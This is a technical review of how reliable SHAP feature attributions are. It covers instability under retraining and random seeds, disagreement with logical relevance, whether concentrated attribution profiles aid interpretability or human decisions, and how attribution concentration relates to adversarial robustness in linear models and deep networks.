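Retraining on different data changes the model, so even exact attributions can change. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to distinguish two types of leukaemia using 7,129 gene-expression measurements from 72 samples. They split the samples into training and test data in three ways and trained a model on each split. All three models classified their test data perfectly, but their top three genes by attribution differed substantially. With so many genes and so few samples, many different sets of genes can probably separate the two types.

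Their remedy is to refit the model many times on bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the data with replacement. After each refit, they compute SHAP values for the examples left out and add up each feature's absolute values to get a total, $U_j$. They then score the feature by

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the proportion of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. The score combines three components: how often the feature is active ($1 - P_{0j}$), how strong it is ($m_j$), and how stable it is ($m_j/s_j$).

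Xiang and colleagues tested RoSHAP on simulated data with 600 examples and 1,000 features, 10 of which carried information about the label. According to their table, SHAP values from a single run ranked five of the 10 among the top 12 features and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP ranked that feature first and eight of the 10 among the top 12.

The zero was the correct attribution for that model if its trees never split on the most informative feature. RoSHAP measures which features the training procedure tends to use. That is more relevant for finding genes to study in a laboratory, but a hospital that deploys one model still needs that model's attributions.

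RoSHAP scores are also unsuitable for measuring concentration. If four features have median totals in the ratio 7:1:1:1 and equal standard deviations, squaring the medians changes the ratio to 49:1:1:1 and raises the leading feature's share from 70 to 94 percent.

Xiang and colleagues propose using as few as 10 bootstrap runs to reduce computation, arguing that the totals are approximately normally distributed. Their proof assumes that the attributions for different examples are independent. But within one run, all attributions come from the same fitted model, so if the trees leave out a feature, its attributions are all zero. In the simulation, the totals for two informative features were zero in 27.6 and 37 percent of the 1,000 runs. One of them ranked 53rd with 1,000 runs but 317th with 10. A small number of runs seems adequate only for strong features.

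Unstable rankings may matter little for prediction. In a dataset of 166 measurements on molecules, many features had similar attributions. Xiang and colleagues retrained models on the top features chosen by each of five importance measures, including RoSHAP and ordinary SHAP, and the models performed about equally well.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, isolate a narrower effect of the data. They keep a tree's splits fixed and ask how far its attributions could move if a few more training examples, with unknown labels, landed in its leaves. With fixed splits, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the values $w_\ell$ in the leaves,

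$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} a_{i,\ell}\, w_\ell,$$

where the weights $a_{i,\ell}$ do not depend on the leaf values. The possible range of each leaf value therefore determines an interval for the attribution.

Small leaves make these intervals wide. If a leaf contains two patients, one of whom died, its predicted risk is 0.5, and one more patient could move it as low as 0.33 or as high as 0.67. If it contains 200 patients, 100 of whom died, the range is only 0.498 to 0.502. The intervals therefore show which attributions depend on very little data, but they leave out changes in the splits themselves, which refitting the model would capture.

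### Equally accurate models

Even with the same training data, different random seeds can produce models that are equally accurate but have different attributions. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. She trained 200 networks on each of five splits of the data, varying only the random seed within each split. For every network, she averaged the SHAP values over predictions close to 50 percent, then grouped the networks by the direction of the resulting vectors.

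The method found two groups in all five divisions, although average accuracy was between 85.2 and 85.5 percent and varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points across seeds. Two networks from different groups gave the same person a 50 percent probability of a high income, but capital gains had a strong negative attribution in one and a weak negative attribution in the other. The method found only one group among networks trained to diagnose breast cancer.

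Bensmail interprets the two groups as distinct predictive mechanisms, but the evidence for a clear division is weak. She measures separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own group and to the other one, and has a maximum of 1. Her scores range from 0.41 to 0.57. Cutting a line of evenly spaced points in half gives about 0.63, even though such points have no natural groups. In her logistic regression results, the attributions moved along a continuous path as she varied the strength of the penalty on the weights, yet the method still divided them into two groups. The networks may vary along a continuum rather than fall into two types, but their attributions do differ while their accuracy does not.

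This makes selective reporting easy. Bensmail's published entropies imply that the smaller group contained between 34 and 41 percent of the networks. Even at 34 percent, a researcher who preferred that group's explanation and trained five networks would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one with that explanation, and could report it without losing any accuracy. Researchers could also select a model for its concentration. If the effective number of features is roughly normally distributed across seeds, the most concentrated of ten models will be about 1.5 standard deviations more concentrated than the average. Researchers can avoid this by deciding how to choose a model before they look at the attributions, and by reporting the range of concentration across all the seeds.

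Differences between model families can be much larger. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) compared 12 model families on a task from cancer vaccine design, predicting which neoantigens provoke an immune response. Neoantigens are protein fragments, or peptides, that arise from mutations in a tumour. The data contained 199 peptides and seven features, including each peptide's source gene and its HLA type, the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide on the cell surface.

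The families disagreed about which feature mattered most:

- In the five families that give every gene its own weight, such as logistic regression, the source gene received 68.7 to 81.7 percent of the total mean absolute SHAP value. HLA type received 8.4 to 14.3 percent.
- In the six tree-based families, HLA type received 36.9 to 59.7 percent and the source gene at most 3.7 percent.

Accuracy did not clearly separate the families. Averaged over the two classes, it ranged from 0.709 to 0.760 in the first set of families and from 0.702 to 0.733 in the second, while results for most families varied by 0.07 or more across folds.

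González then removed the source gene and retrained every model. The mean score fell only from 0.719 to 0.714. When he removed HLA type as well, it fell to 0.629 and every model family did worse. He also shuffled the genes among the peptides and retrained the models. In four of the five families that had ranked the gene first, the shuffled column received about as much attribution as the real one, with real-to-shuffled ratios between 0.98 and 1.04. The fifth, a support vector machine, had a ratio of 1.45, but González draws no conclusion from it because its shuffled runs varied implausibly little.

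The models had probably learned something useless, which SHAP described correctly, although González describes the result as a failure of SHAP. The data contain 173 genes for 199 peptides, so a model with a separate weight for each gene can partly memorise its training examples. SHAP measured how much the prediction for a training peptide depends on those weights. They do little for accuracy on new data, because a new peptide will often come from a gene the model has never seen.

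The benchmark also gives a reason not to prefer concentrated profiles. Linear discriminant analysis, which scored highest on the accuracy measure, has a profile with an effective number of about 2.0 features, compared with 4.8 for LightGBM. Most of the extra concentration comes from a column whose removal would have little effect on the models' average accuracy.

### Different attribution methods

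Two attribution methods can give different attributions for the same prediction from the same model. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem, and their measures of it included how many of the top features two methods share. Disagreement does not always mean that one method is wrong, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows.

SHAP and the removal test in the neoantigen study can also both be right, because the removal test, like ROAR, evaluates retrained models instead of the one that SHAP explains. A researcher who compares two methods should first check that they use the same output scale and reference data and are meant to answer the same question. If the methods still disagree after these checks, averaging their attributions would only hide the disagreement, but deliberately changing the model's inputs can help determine which method is more accurate.

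### Stable but wrong

Stability alone is not evidence of accuracy. A method that gave every feature the same score for every input and model would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme case. People often speed up SHAP by replacing the background data with cluster centres found by the K-means algorithm. On the borrower data, this made repeated runs much more consistent. They then compared the results with attributions that used all the training data as background. For a decision tree, the top three features differed in 89 percent of comparisons when the background came from K-means and in 6 percent when it was sampled at random. The cluster centres define a different value function, so the K-means attributions may be accurate for that function. But a reader who assumes that the background represents the actual borrowers would get a stable and often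 wrong list of the most important features.

Sengupta and colleagues propose four axioms for reliable explanations:

- Small changes to the input should cause only small changes in the attributions.
- Merging redundant features should give a consistent result.
- Attributions should change smoothly as the model changes.
- Attributions should be robust to small distribution shifts.

They measure reliability with an index,

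$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original attributions and those obtained after a small change of the relevant kind. A constant explanation has $\Delta = 0$ and gets the maximum score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the index should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

In their comparison of methods, measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, scored consistently higher than SHAP and gradient methods. But these measures describe a whole dataset, not individual predictions, so changing one input should barely affect them. The index can also depend on units. An average distance of 0.04 between attributions measured as probabilities gives an index of 0.96. Expressing the same attributions in percentage points raises the distance to 4 and lowers the index to 0.2, unless the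 chosen distance ignores scale.

The axiom about model changes can conflict with faithfulness. Two of Bensmail's networks might make nearly identical predictions while relying differently on capital gains. A faithful method should then give them different attributions, but a method that gave them the same ones, failing to show a real difference, would score better on stability.

Stable attributions across retraining are evidence that the data and training procedure consistently lead to similar models, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether a result depends on a lucky seed. Bensmail goes further and writes that when all the networks fall into one group, as they did for breast cancer, "explanation-based interpretation can be considered reliable". But every network learned from the same patients, so if a measurement error had made one feature look predictive, the networks could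 all have learned to rely on it, and their attributions would have agreed just as well.

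## Whether a concentrated profile makes a model interpretable

Researchers call a model interpretable in at least three senses. It may have a short explanation, which names only a few features. It may be simulatable, meaning that a person can work out what it will output for a given input. Or it may come with explanations that help people make better decisions. A concentrated profile allows a short explanation almost by definition. Getting from there to the other two senses takes an argument with three premises:

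1. If a profile is concentrated, the prediction depends mainly on the few features with large attributions.
2. If a prediction depends mainly on a few features, a person who knows which ones can predict how the model will behave.
3. If people can predict how a model will behave, they make better decisions with it.

Each premise can fail, even when the attributions are exact.

### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

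Starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have published counterexamples to the idea that large attributions identify what a prediction depends on. They compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any member. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and changing it alone never changes the prediction.

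*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several ways in which Shapley values can disagree with feature relevance. An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant one can get zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value.

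Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a simpler case with two features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Suppose all four combinations are equally common in the background data. The average output is 0.75. Knowing only $x_1$ makes the expected output 1, and knowing only $x_2$ makes it 1.25. So $x_1$ adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is 0. Similarly, $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The profile is as concentrated as possible, but all of the attribution is on the irrelevant feature.

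The zero for $x_1$ is a coincidence. If $x_2$ were 1 in 90 percent of the background examples instead of half, the attributions would be −0.2 for $x_1$ and 0.05 for $x_2$, and $x_1$ would have 80 percent of the total. The credit for $x_2$ is harder to avoid because, under the marginal rule, it equals the proportion of background examples in which both features are 0. The problem can also occur without sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous model with a limited slope in which the relevant feature gets zero.

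A natural reply is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the background average among the features. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output, because it rules out the −0.5. Logical relevance concerns what would guarantee the prediction for this input. Létoffé and colleagues distinguish explanations that answer a "Why?" question by selecting features from those that assign relative importance. But they define a SHAP score as misleading whenever it disagrees with relevance, which assumes that both should measure the same thing.

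This reply defends SHAP but not the first premise, because someone who concluded from the profile that the prediction depends on $x_2$ would still be wrong. The case also differs from that of a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but can change the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

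In the example, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains $x_1$, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

Checking sufficiency is too slow for many complex models, so the nuSHAP software can check it on a sample of inputs instead. If the sample is the training data, this can wrongly give credit to a feature the model ignores. For example, suppose the data include a unique number for each patient, which the model doesn't use. No other row has the same number, so fixing it guarantees the prediction within the sample.

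They compared the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation", which is too strong. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1, and it averaged 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for the iris flower data. Some of the iris overlap is due to chance, because that dataset has only four features. The comparison does show that the choice of score often matters in practice, but it doesn't show which score is more useful.

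### Few features, hidden rule

A person can know which features matter to a model and still be unable to predict its output. A simple example is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. With a uniform background, the average output is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when only one feature is known. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0, so each feature contributes 0 if it is added first and −0.5 if it is added second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, −0.25.

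An additive model, $h(x) = 1 - (x_1 + x_2)/2$, has the same average, the same output at (1, 1) and the same two attributions. But the two models respond differently when the features change:

| Input | Exclusive-or | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

If a model computes the exclusive-or of two features, changing either one flips the output completely, and changing both has no effect. A reader can't tell from the attributions whether the model works this way or whether each change moves the output halfway.

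The missing information is in the interaction, the part of the output that the separate effects of the features do not account for. For two features, its value is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

This is $0 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for exclusive-or and 0 for the additive model. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, split a whole model into main effects, pairwise interactions and higher-order interactions, from which they recover the marginal SHAP values. If $m_k$ is the main effect of feature $k$ and $m_{kj}$ is its interaction with feature $j$, then

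$$\phi_k = m_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} m_{kj} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<l} m_{kjl} + \dots$$

SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved and adds the shares to their main effects. Reporting the interactions separately would solve the problem for exclusive-or, but it would make the explanation longer, since a model with 30 features has 435 possible pairs. The corrected scores don't help either, because both features are necessary to guarantee the output of exclusive-or, so each gets one half.

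Suppose a model has 30 features but uses only two, as coordinates on an eight-by-eight checkerboard, and outputs 1 on light squares and 0 on dark ones. Exclusive-or is the two-by-two version of this model. With a uniform background, each coordinate gets an attribution of 0.25 on every light square and −0.25 on every dark one, and the other 28 features get zero. The effective number of features is always 2. A 100-by-100 board produces exactly the same profiles, even though a tiny change in either coordinate may now flip the output.

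A concentrated profile narrows the search to two features but does not show how they combine, so a person who has only the profile does not know where one square of the checkerboard ends and the next begins. Simulating the checkerboard is easy for a person who knows the rule, which is to add the row and column numbers and check whether the sum is even.

### Many features, simple rule

A model can be easy to understand even when its attributions are spread evenly over many features. Suppose a scorecard has 30 yes-or-no questions and gives one point for each "yes". Anyone can calculate the score by counting, and can see that changing any answer moves it by one point. If half the people in the background data answered "yes" to each question, every "yes" gets an attribution of 0.5 and every "no" gets −0.5, so the effective number of features is 30, the highest possible. A chart of the five largest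 attributions would show five arbitrary questions and 17 percent of the total.

In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) propose three measures that separate these cases. The first is the number of features a model uses, which they estimate by replacing a feature's values with others from the data and checking whether any prediction changes.

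The second measure is interaction strength. Molnar and colleagues estimate each feature's main effect by accumulating the average changes in the prediction as the feature increases. They add the main effects together to get an approximation, $f_{\text{main}}$, and measure how much of the model's variation it misses:

$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - f_{\text{main}}(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - f_0\bigr)^2},$$

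where $f_0$ is the average prediction. The scorecard has an interaction strength of 0. The checkerboard has an interaction strength of 1, because each coordinate's average effect is flat.

The third measure, main effect complexity, is roughly the average number of straight-line pieces needed to approximate a feature's main effect, so a linear effect scores 1. The average gives more weight to the features that vary the prediction most.

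Molnar and colleagues used these measures to look for good compromises between simplicity and accuracy in predicting the quality of 4,870 white wines from 11 chemical properties. Three of the 27 resulting models show why counting features is not enough:

| Model | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
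| Support vector machine | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Single decision tree | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.59 |

The support vector machine and the single tree have almost the same error. The tree uses fewer features, but the support vector machine behaves like a simple weighted sum, so one number per feature describes it well. Which model is easier to understand depends on what a person wants to use it for. The boosted trees predict much better than either, but one number per feature would leave out most of what they do.

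Interaction strength alone doesn't measure interpretability, though. On a dataset of superconducting materials, a decision tree two levels deep used three features and had an interaction strength of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest that used all 81. A person can follow the small tree by answering two yes-or-no questions. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore this kind of structure and can be high for short trees.

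Another approach is to count the steps a person needs to run the model by hand. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run models on given inputs and work out how small changes to an input would affect the prediction. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of operations rose. By this count, the checkerboard is easier than the scorecard, provided the person has the rule.

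Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead judge interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about individual predictions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, they prove that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable in this sense than neural networks. They find that whether linear models or trees are more interpretable depends on the question. Their definition compares whole classes of models, so it does not distinguish a linear model with three large weights from one with 30 equal weights.

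### Simulation and decisions in experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people gain from a model with fewer features. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, four groups used a model with either two or eight features and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest \$100,000, were the same for the ordinary apartments in the test.

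The two-feature model added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted \$260,000. People who saw these coefficients guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups. People who saw all eight coefficients were the least accurate, behind even those who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same pattern.

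This supports the second premise for a simple additive model and qualifies the scorecard example. The eight-feature model was just as transparent in principle, but its weights were unequal and the arithmetic was harder. The six extra features also had little effect, changing the predicted price by between 0.3 and 12 percent for the ten ordinary test apartments. A display that left them out would probably have helped people to simulate the model.

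Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. People who saw the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, since its estimates for ordinary apartments were more accurate than theirs.

Seeing the coefficients also made some mistakes harder to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented one test apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at \$1,516,000, of which the bathrooms contributed \$1,050,000. The researchers considered this far too high, because the model does not account for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In both experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not. The number of features had no significant effect on how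 close people stayed in the first experiment and only a borderline one in the second.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. The coefficients again made people defer more to the model when there was no message, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

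The participants were laypeople, and a developer may benefit more from a short, clear model. The researchers could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the test. Even so, the third premise requires a person both to simulate the model and to notice when it handles a case badly.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP explanations more directly than studies of coefficients or feature counts do. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They always saw the model's risk score, and in some reviews they also saw one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in the unknown features. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated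 their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

No version reliably improved accuracy. Compared with reviews without an explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times as high. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for the best version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful improvement remains possible. The odds of higher confidence were 1.02 to 1.58 times as high, and rose most clearly for the conditional version, one based on counterfactuals and one with an average baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could encourage people to rely on a model without improving their decisions.

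They also tested whether concentration predicted how people responded to individual explanations. They report that "sparsity" was negatively associated with confidence, and take this as evidence against the assumption that explanations with fewer important features are easier to understand. But they measured sparsity as the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is lower when a profile is more concentrated. They do not say whether they reversed this measure in the regression, so the direction of the result is uncertain.

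Of the eight versions, the one with the most concentrated profiles, which drew its background only from cases with particular model outputs, had 0.68 times the average odds of a "clear" rating. The next most concentrated, which used a baseline of zero, had the lowest odds, at 0.57 times the average. Concentration may not be the reason for these low odds, because the versions also differed in which features they ranked highest and how they divided credit among the features.

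The display limits what this experiment can show about short explanations. Participants saw every version as a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute attributions, though the datasets had between 6 and 54 features. A diffuse profile therefore took up no more space than a concentrated one, and participants could not see how much of the total attribution the chart left out.

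## Concentration and robustness to changed inputs

Chalasani and colleagues found that training a classifier to withstand altered inputs makes its attributions more concentrated. Melis and colleagues found that, in malware detectors, more even attributions go with greater robustness. These findings can both be right because the two groups studied different kinds of input change. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model.

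### Small changes to every feature, large changes to a few

A linear model with the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ predicts "yes" when the score is above zero. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. How far the score can fall depends on how we limit the size of $\delta$.

Suppose each feature can move by at most $\varepsilon$, but all of them can move at once. This limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$, its largest absolute entry. In the worst case, every feature moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, and the total drop is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, or $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. Now suppose instead that the absolute changes can add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The worst case then spends the whole amount on the feature with the largest weight, and the drop is $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$. Both are instances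 of one rule:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(-w^\top\delta\bigr) = \varepsilon\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w^\top u.$$

$\|w\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that limits the change. The penalty is therefore on the sum of absolute weights if the norm allows small changes to every feature, and on the largest absolute weight if it allows large changes to a few features.

Suppose model A puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, which averages 1 among "yes" examples. Model B puts a weight of 1/3 on each of ten features, which each average 0.3 among "yes" examples. Every feature averages zero over the whole dataset. A typical "yes" example then scores 1 under both models. Its marginal SHAP values are a single 1 under A and ten values of 0.1 under B, so the effective number of features is 1 for A and 10 for B.

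If every feature falls by 0.4, A's score drops to 0.6 and its prediction stays the same, but B's score drops to −0.33 and its prediction changes. If a single feature falls by 2, A's score drops to −1, while B's drops only to 0.33. If $k$ features can each move by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst drop is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. Model B is therefore more robust when one or two features change, the models are equally robust when three do, and A is more robust when more than three do.

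Concentration alone doesn't explain model A's advantage against small changes. Model C also uses a single feature, but that feature averages only 0.3 among "yes" examples, so the model needs a weight of 10/3 to reach a score of 1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of features | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Score of a typical "yes" example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after every feature falls by 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
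| Score after one feature falls by 2 | −1 | 0.33 | −5.67 |

A and C have identical attribution profiles, yet C is as fragile as B under small changes and far more fragile than either A or B under the large change. A does well because its feature separates the classes strongly. If ten features are equally informative, every way of dividing positive weight among them that gives the same score has the same $\ell_1$ norm, so concentrating the weight does not protect against small changes to every feature.

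### From attributions back to weights

Because a linear model's marginal SHAP values are $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, a large weight on a feature near its mean can produce the same attribution as a small weight on a feature far from its mean. To calculate the worst drop from the attributions, we have to divide by the distances again:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\sum_i \frac{|\phi_i|}{|x_i-\mu_i|}.$$

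This fails for a feature at its mean, which has an attribution of zero whatever its weight. For example, if $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$, both means are zero and the input is (1, 0), then $x_1$ gets all the attribution. But if $x_2$ falls by 0.2, the score drops from 1 to −1.

A linear model's profile shows how resetting features to their means affects the score, because each reset removes exactly that feature's attribution. If all the attributions are positive, resetting any $k$ features lowers the score by at most the top-$k$ share times the total attribution. A hospital that replaces missing measurements with averages could therefore use the profile to judge how much a few missing values might matter. If every feature instead moves a tenth of the way to its mean, the score falls by a tenth of the total attribution, however concentrated the profile is.

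The units also matter. A limit of 0.4 on every feature makes sense for pixels, which share a scale, but not for a patient record that lists age in years and body temperature in degrees. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale, but a measurement that varies a lot between patients isn't necessarily prone to large errors.

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training replaces each training example with an altered version, chosen within a set limit to raise the model's loss as much as possible. Chalasani and colleagues analysed it for one-layer models, such as logistic regression, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Write the label $y$ as 1 or −1 and the ordinary loss as $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ never decreases. The dual-norm rule then gives the worst-case loss directly:

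$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\bigl(-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\bigr) = g\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^\top x\bigr).$$

The sum of absolute weights also appears in the lasso penalty, but here it sits inside the loss. One step of gradient descent on this loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes a nonzero weight by

$$\Delta w_i = g'(\cdot)\,\bigl(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\bigr).$$

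The term $yx_i$ moves the weight in the direction that helps predict the label, while the other term pulls it towards zero. Both are multiplied by the slope of the loss, so the pull towards zero weakens on examples that the model classifies correctly by a large margin, whereas the pull from a lasso penalty stays the same.

The theorem concerns the average of such a step. Suppose we shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are $a_i$ and $-a_i$, where the size of $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the label. Take a set $S$ of features that is independent of the other features once the label is known. If $g$ is convex, then

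$$\bar\Delta_S \le \bar g'\,(a_S - \varepsilon),$$

where $\bar g'$ is the average slope of the loss. $\bar\Delta_S$ is the average change in the weights, counted as positive when a weight moves away from zero, and $a_S$ is the average strength, counted as positive when it has the same sign as the weight. Both averages give more influence to features with larger weights. If $a_S$ is less than $\varepsilon$, the weights shrink on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, model B's features, with a strength of 0.3, would lose weight, but the bound would allow model A's feature, with a strength of 1, to gain it.

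The theorem describes the expected effect of one training step, not the final weights. It gives only an upper bound, so it proves that weak features lose weight but not that strong features keep theirs.

In a one-layer model, sparser weights lead to sparser Integrated Gradients attributions, because each attribution is proportional to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Chalasani and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to deep networks, and compared adversarial training against an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights. The table shows the rise in the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients attributions and the percentage of accuracy lost on unaltered data, both relative to ordinary training. The results for the image datasets come from deep networks, and those for the other two datasets come from logistic regression.

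| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, $\ell_1$ penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Adversarial training produced similar gains when measured with DeepSHAP, 0.06 on the digits and 0.08 on the clothing. For logistic regression, the $\ell_1$ penalty made attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did. The penalty had much less effect in deep networks, probably because no single weight connects an input directly to the output.

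In these results, robust training led to concentrated attributions. Inferring robustness from a concentrated profile reverses that direction, and requires knowing whether models that are concentrated for other reasons are also robust. The Spambase model with the $\ell_1$ penalty would be a good test because it was nearly as concentrated as the adversarially trained one, but the comparison includes its accuracy only on unaltered emails.

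### Later evidence from deep networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured concentration and robustness for the same networks. They trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and tested them on ordinary images and on images altered to cause mistakes. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

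| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, altered images (%) | Gini index, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 9.5 → 67.7 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 4.8 → 54.3 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 1.6 → 12.2 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

Concentration and robustness rose together on all three datasets, but accuracy fell much more than in the earlier study. The Gini index is still a poor guide to robustness. An ordinary Fashion-MNIST network had an index of 0.77 and classified 9.5 percent of altered images correctly, while an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an index of 0.71 and classified 54.3 percent correctly. The datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it rules out a universal threshold above which a network counts as robust.

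Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They study what happens as the number of training examples and hidden units grows without limit, while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on squared weights shrink to zero at matching rates. Under certain conditions on the data and the loss, they prove that a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

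$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The integral is the average dual norm of the model's gradient over the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the complexity of the network. The gradient thus plays the role of the weights in the linear model. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the dual norm is again the $\ell_1$ norm, which favours gradients with few large entries.

They illustrate this with two-dimensional data in which the labels inside a central square are coin flips, so no decision boundary inside the square is more accurate than another. Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gave boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, where the model responded to one feature at a time. When they limited the Euclidean length of the changes instead, the boundary ran roughly diagonally, so the model responded to both features. Since the data were the same, the difference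 in how concentrated the gradient was came from the kind of change used in training.

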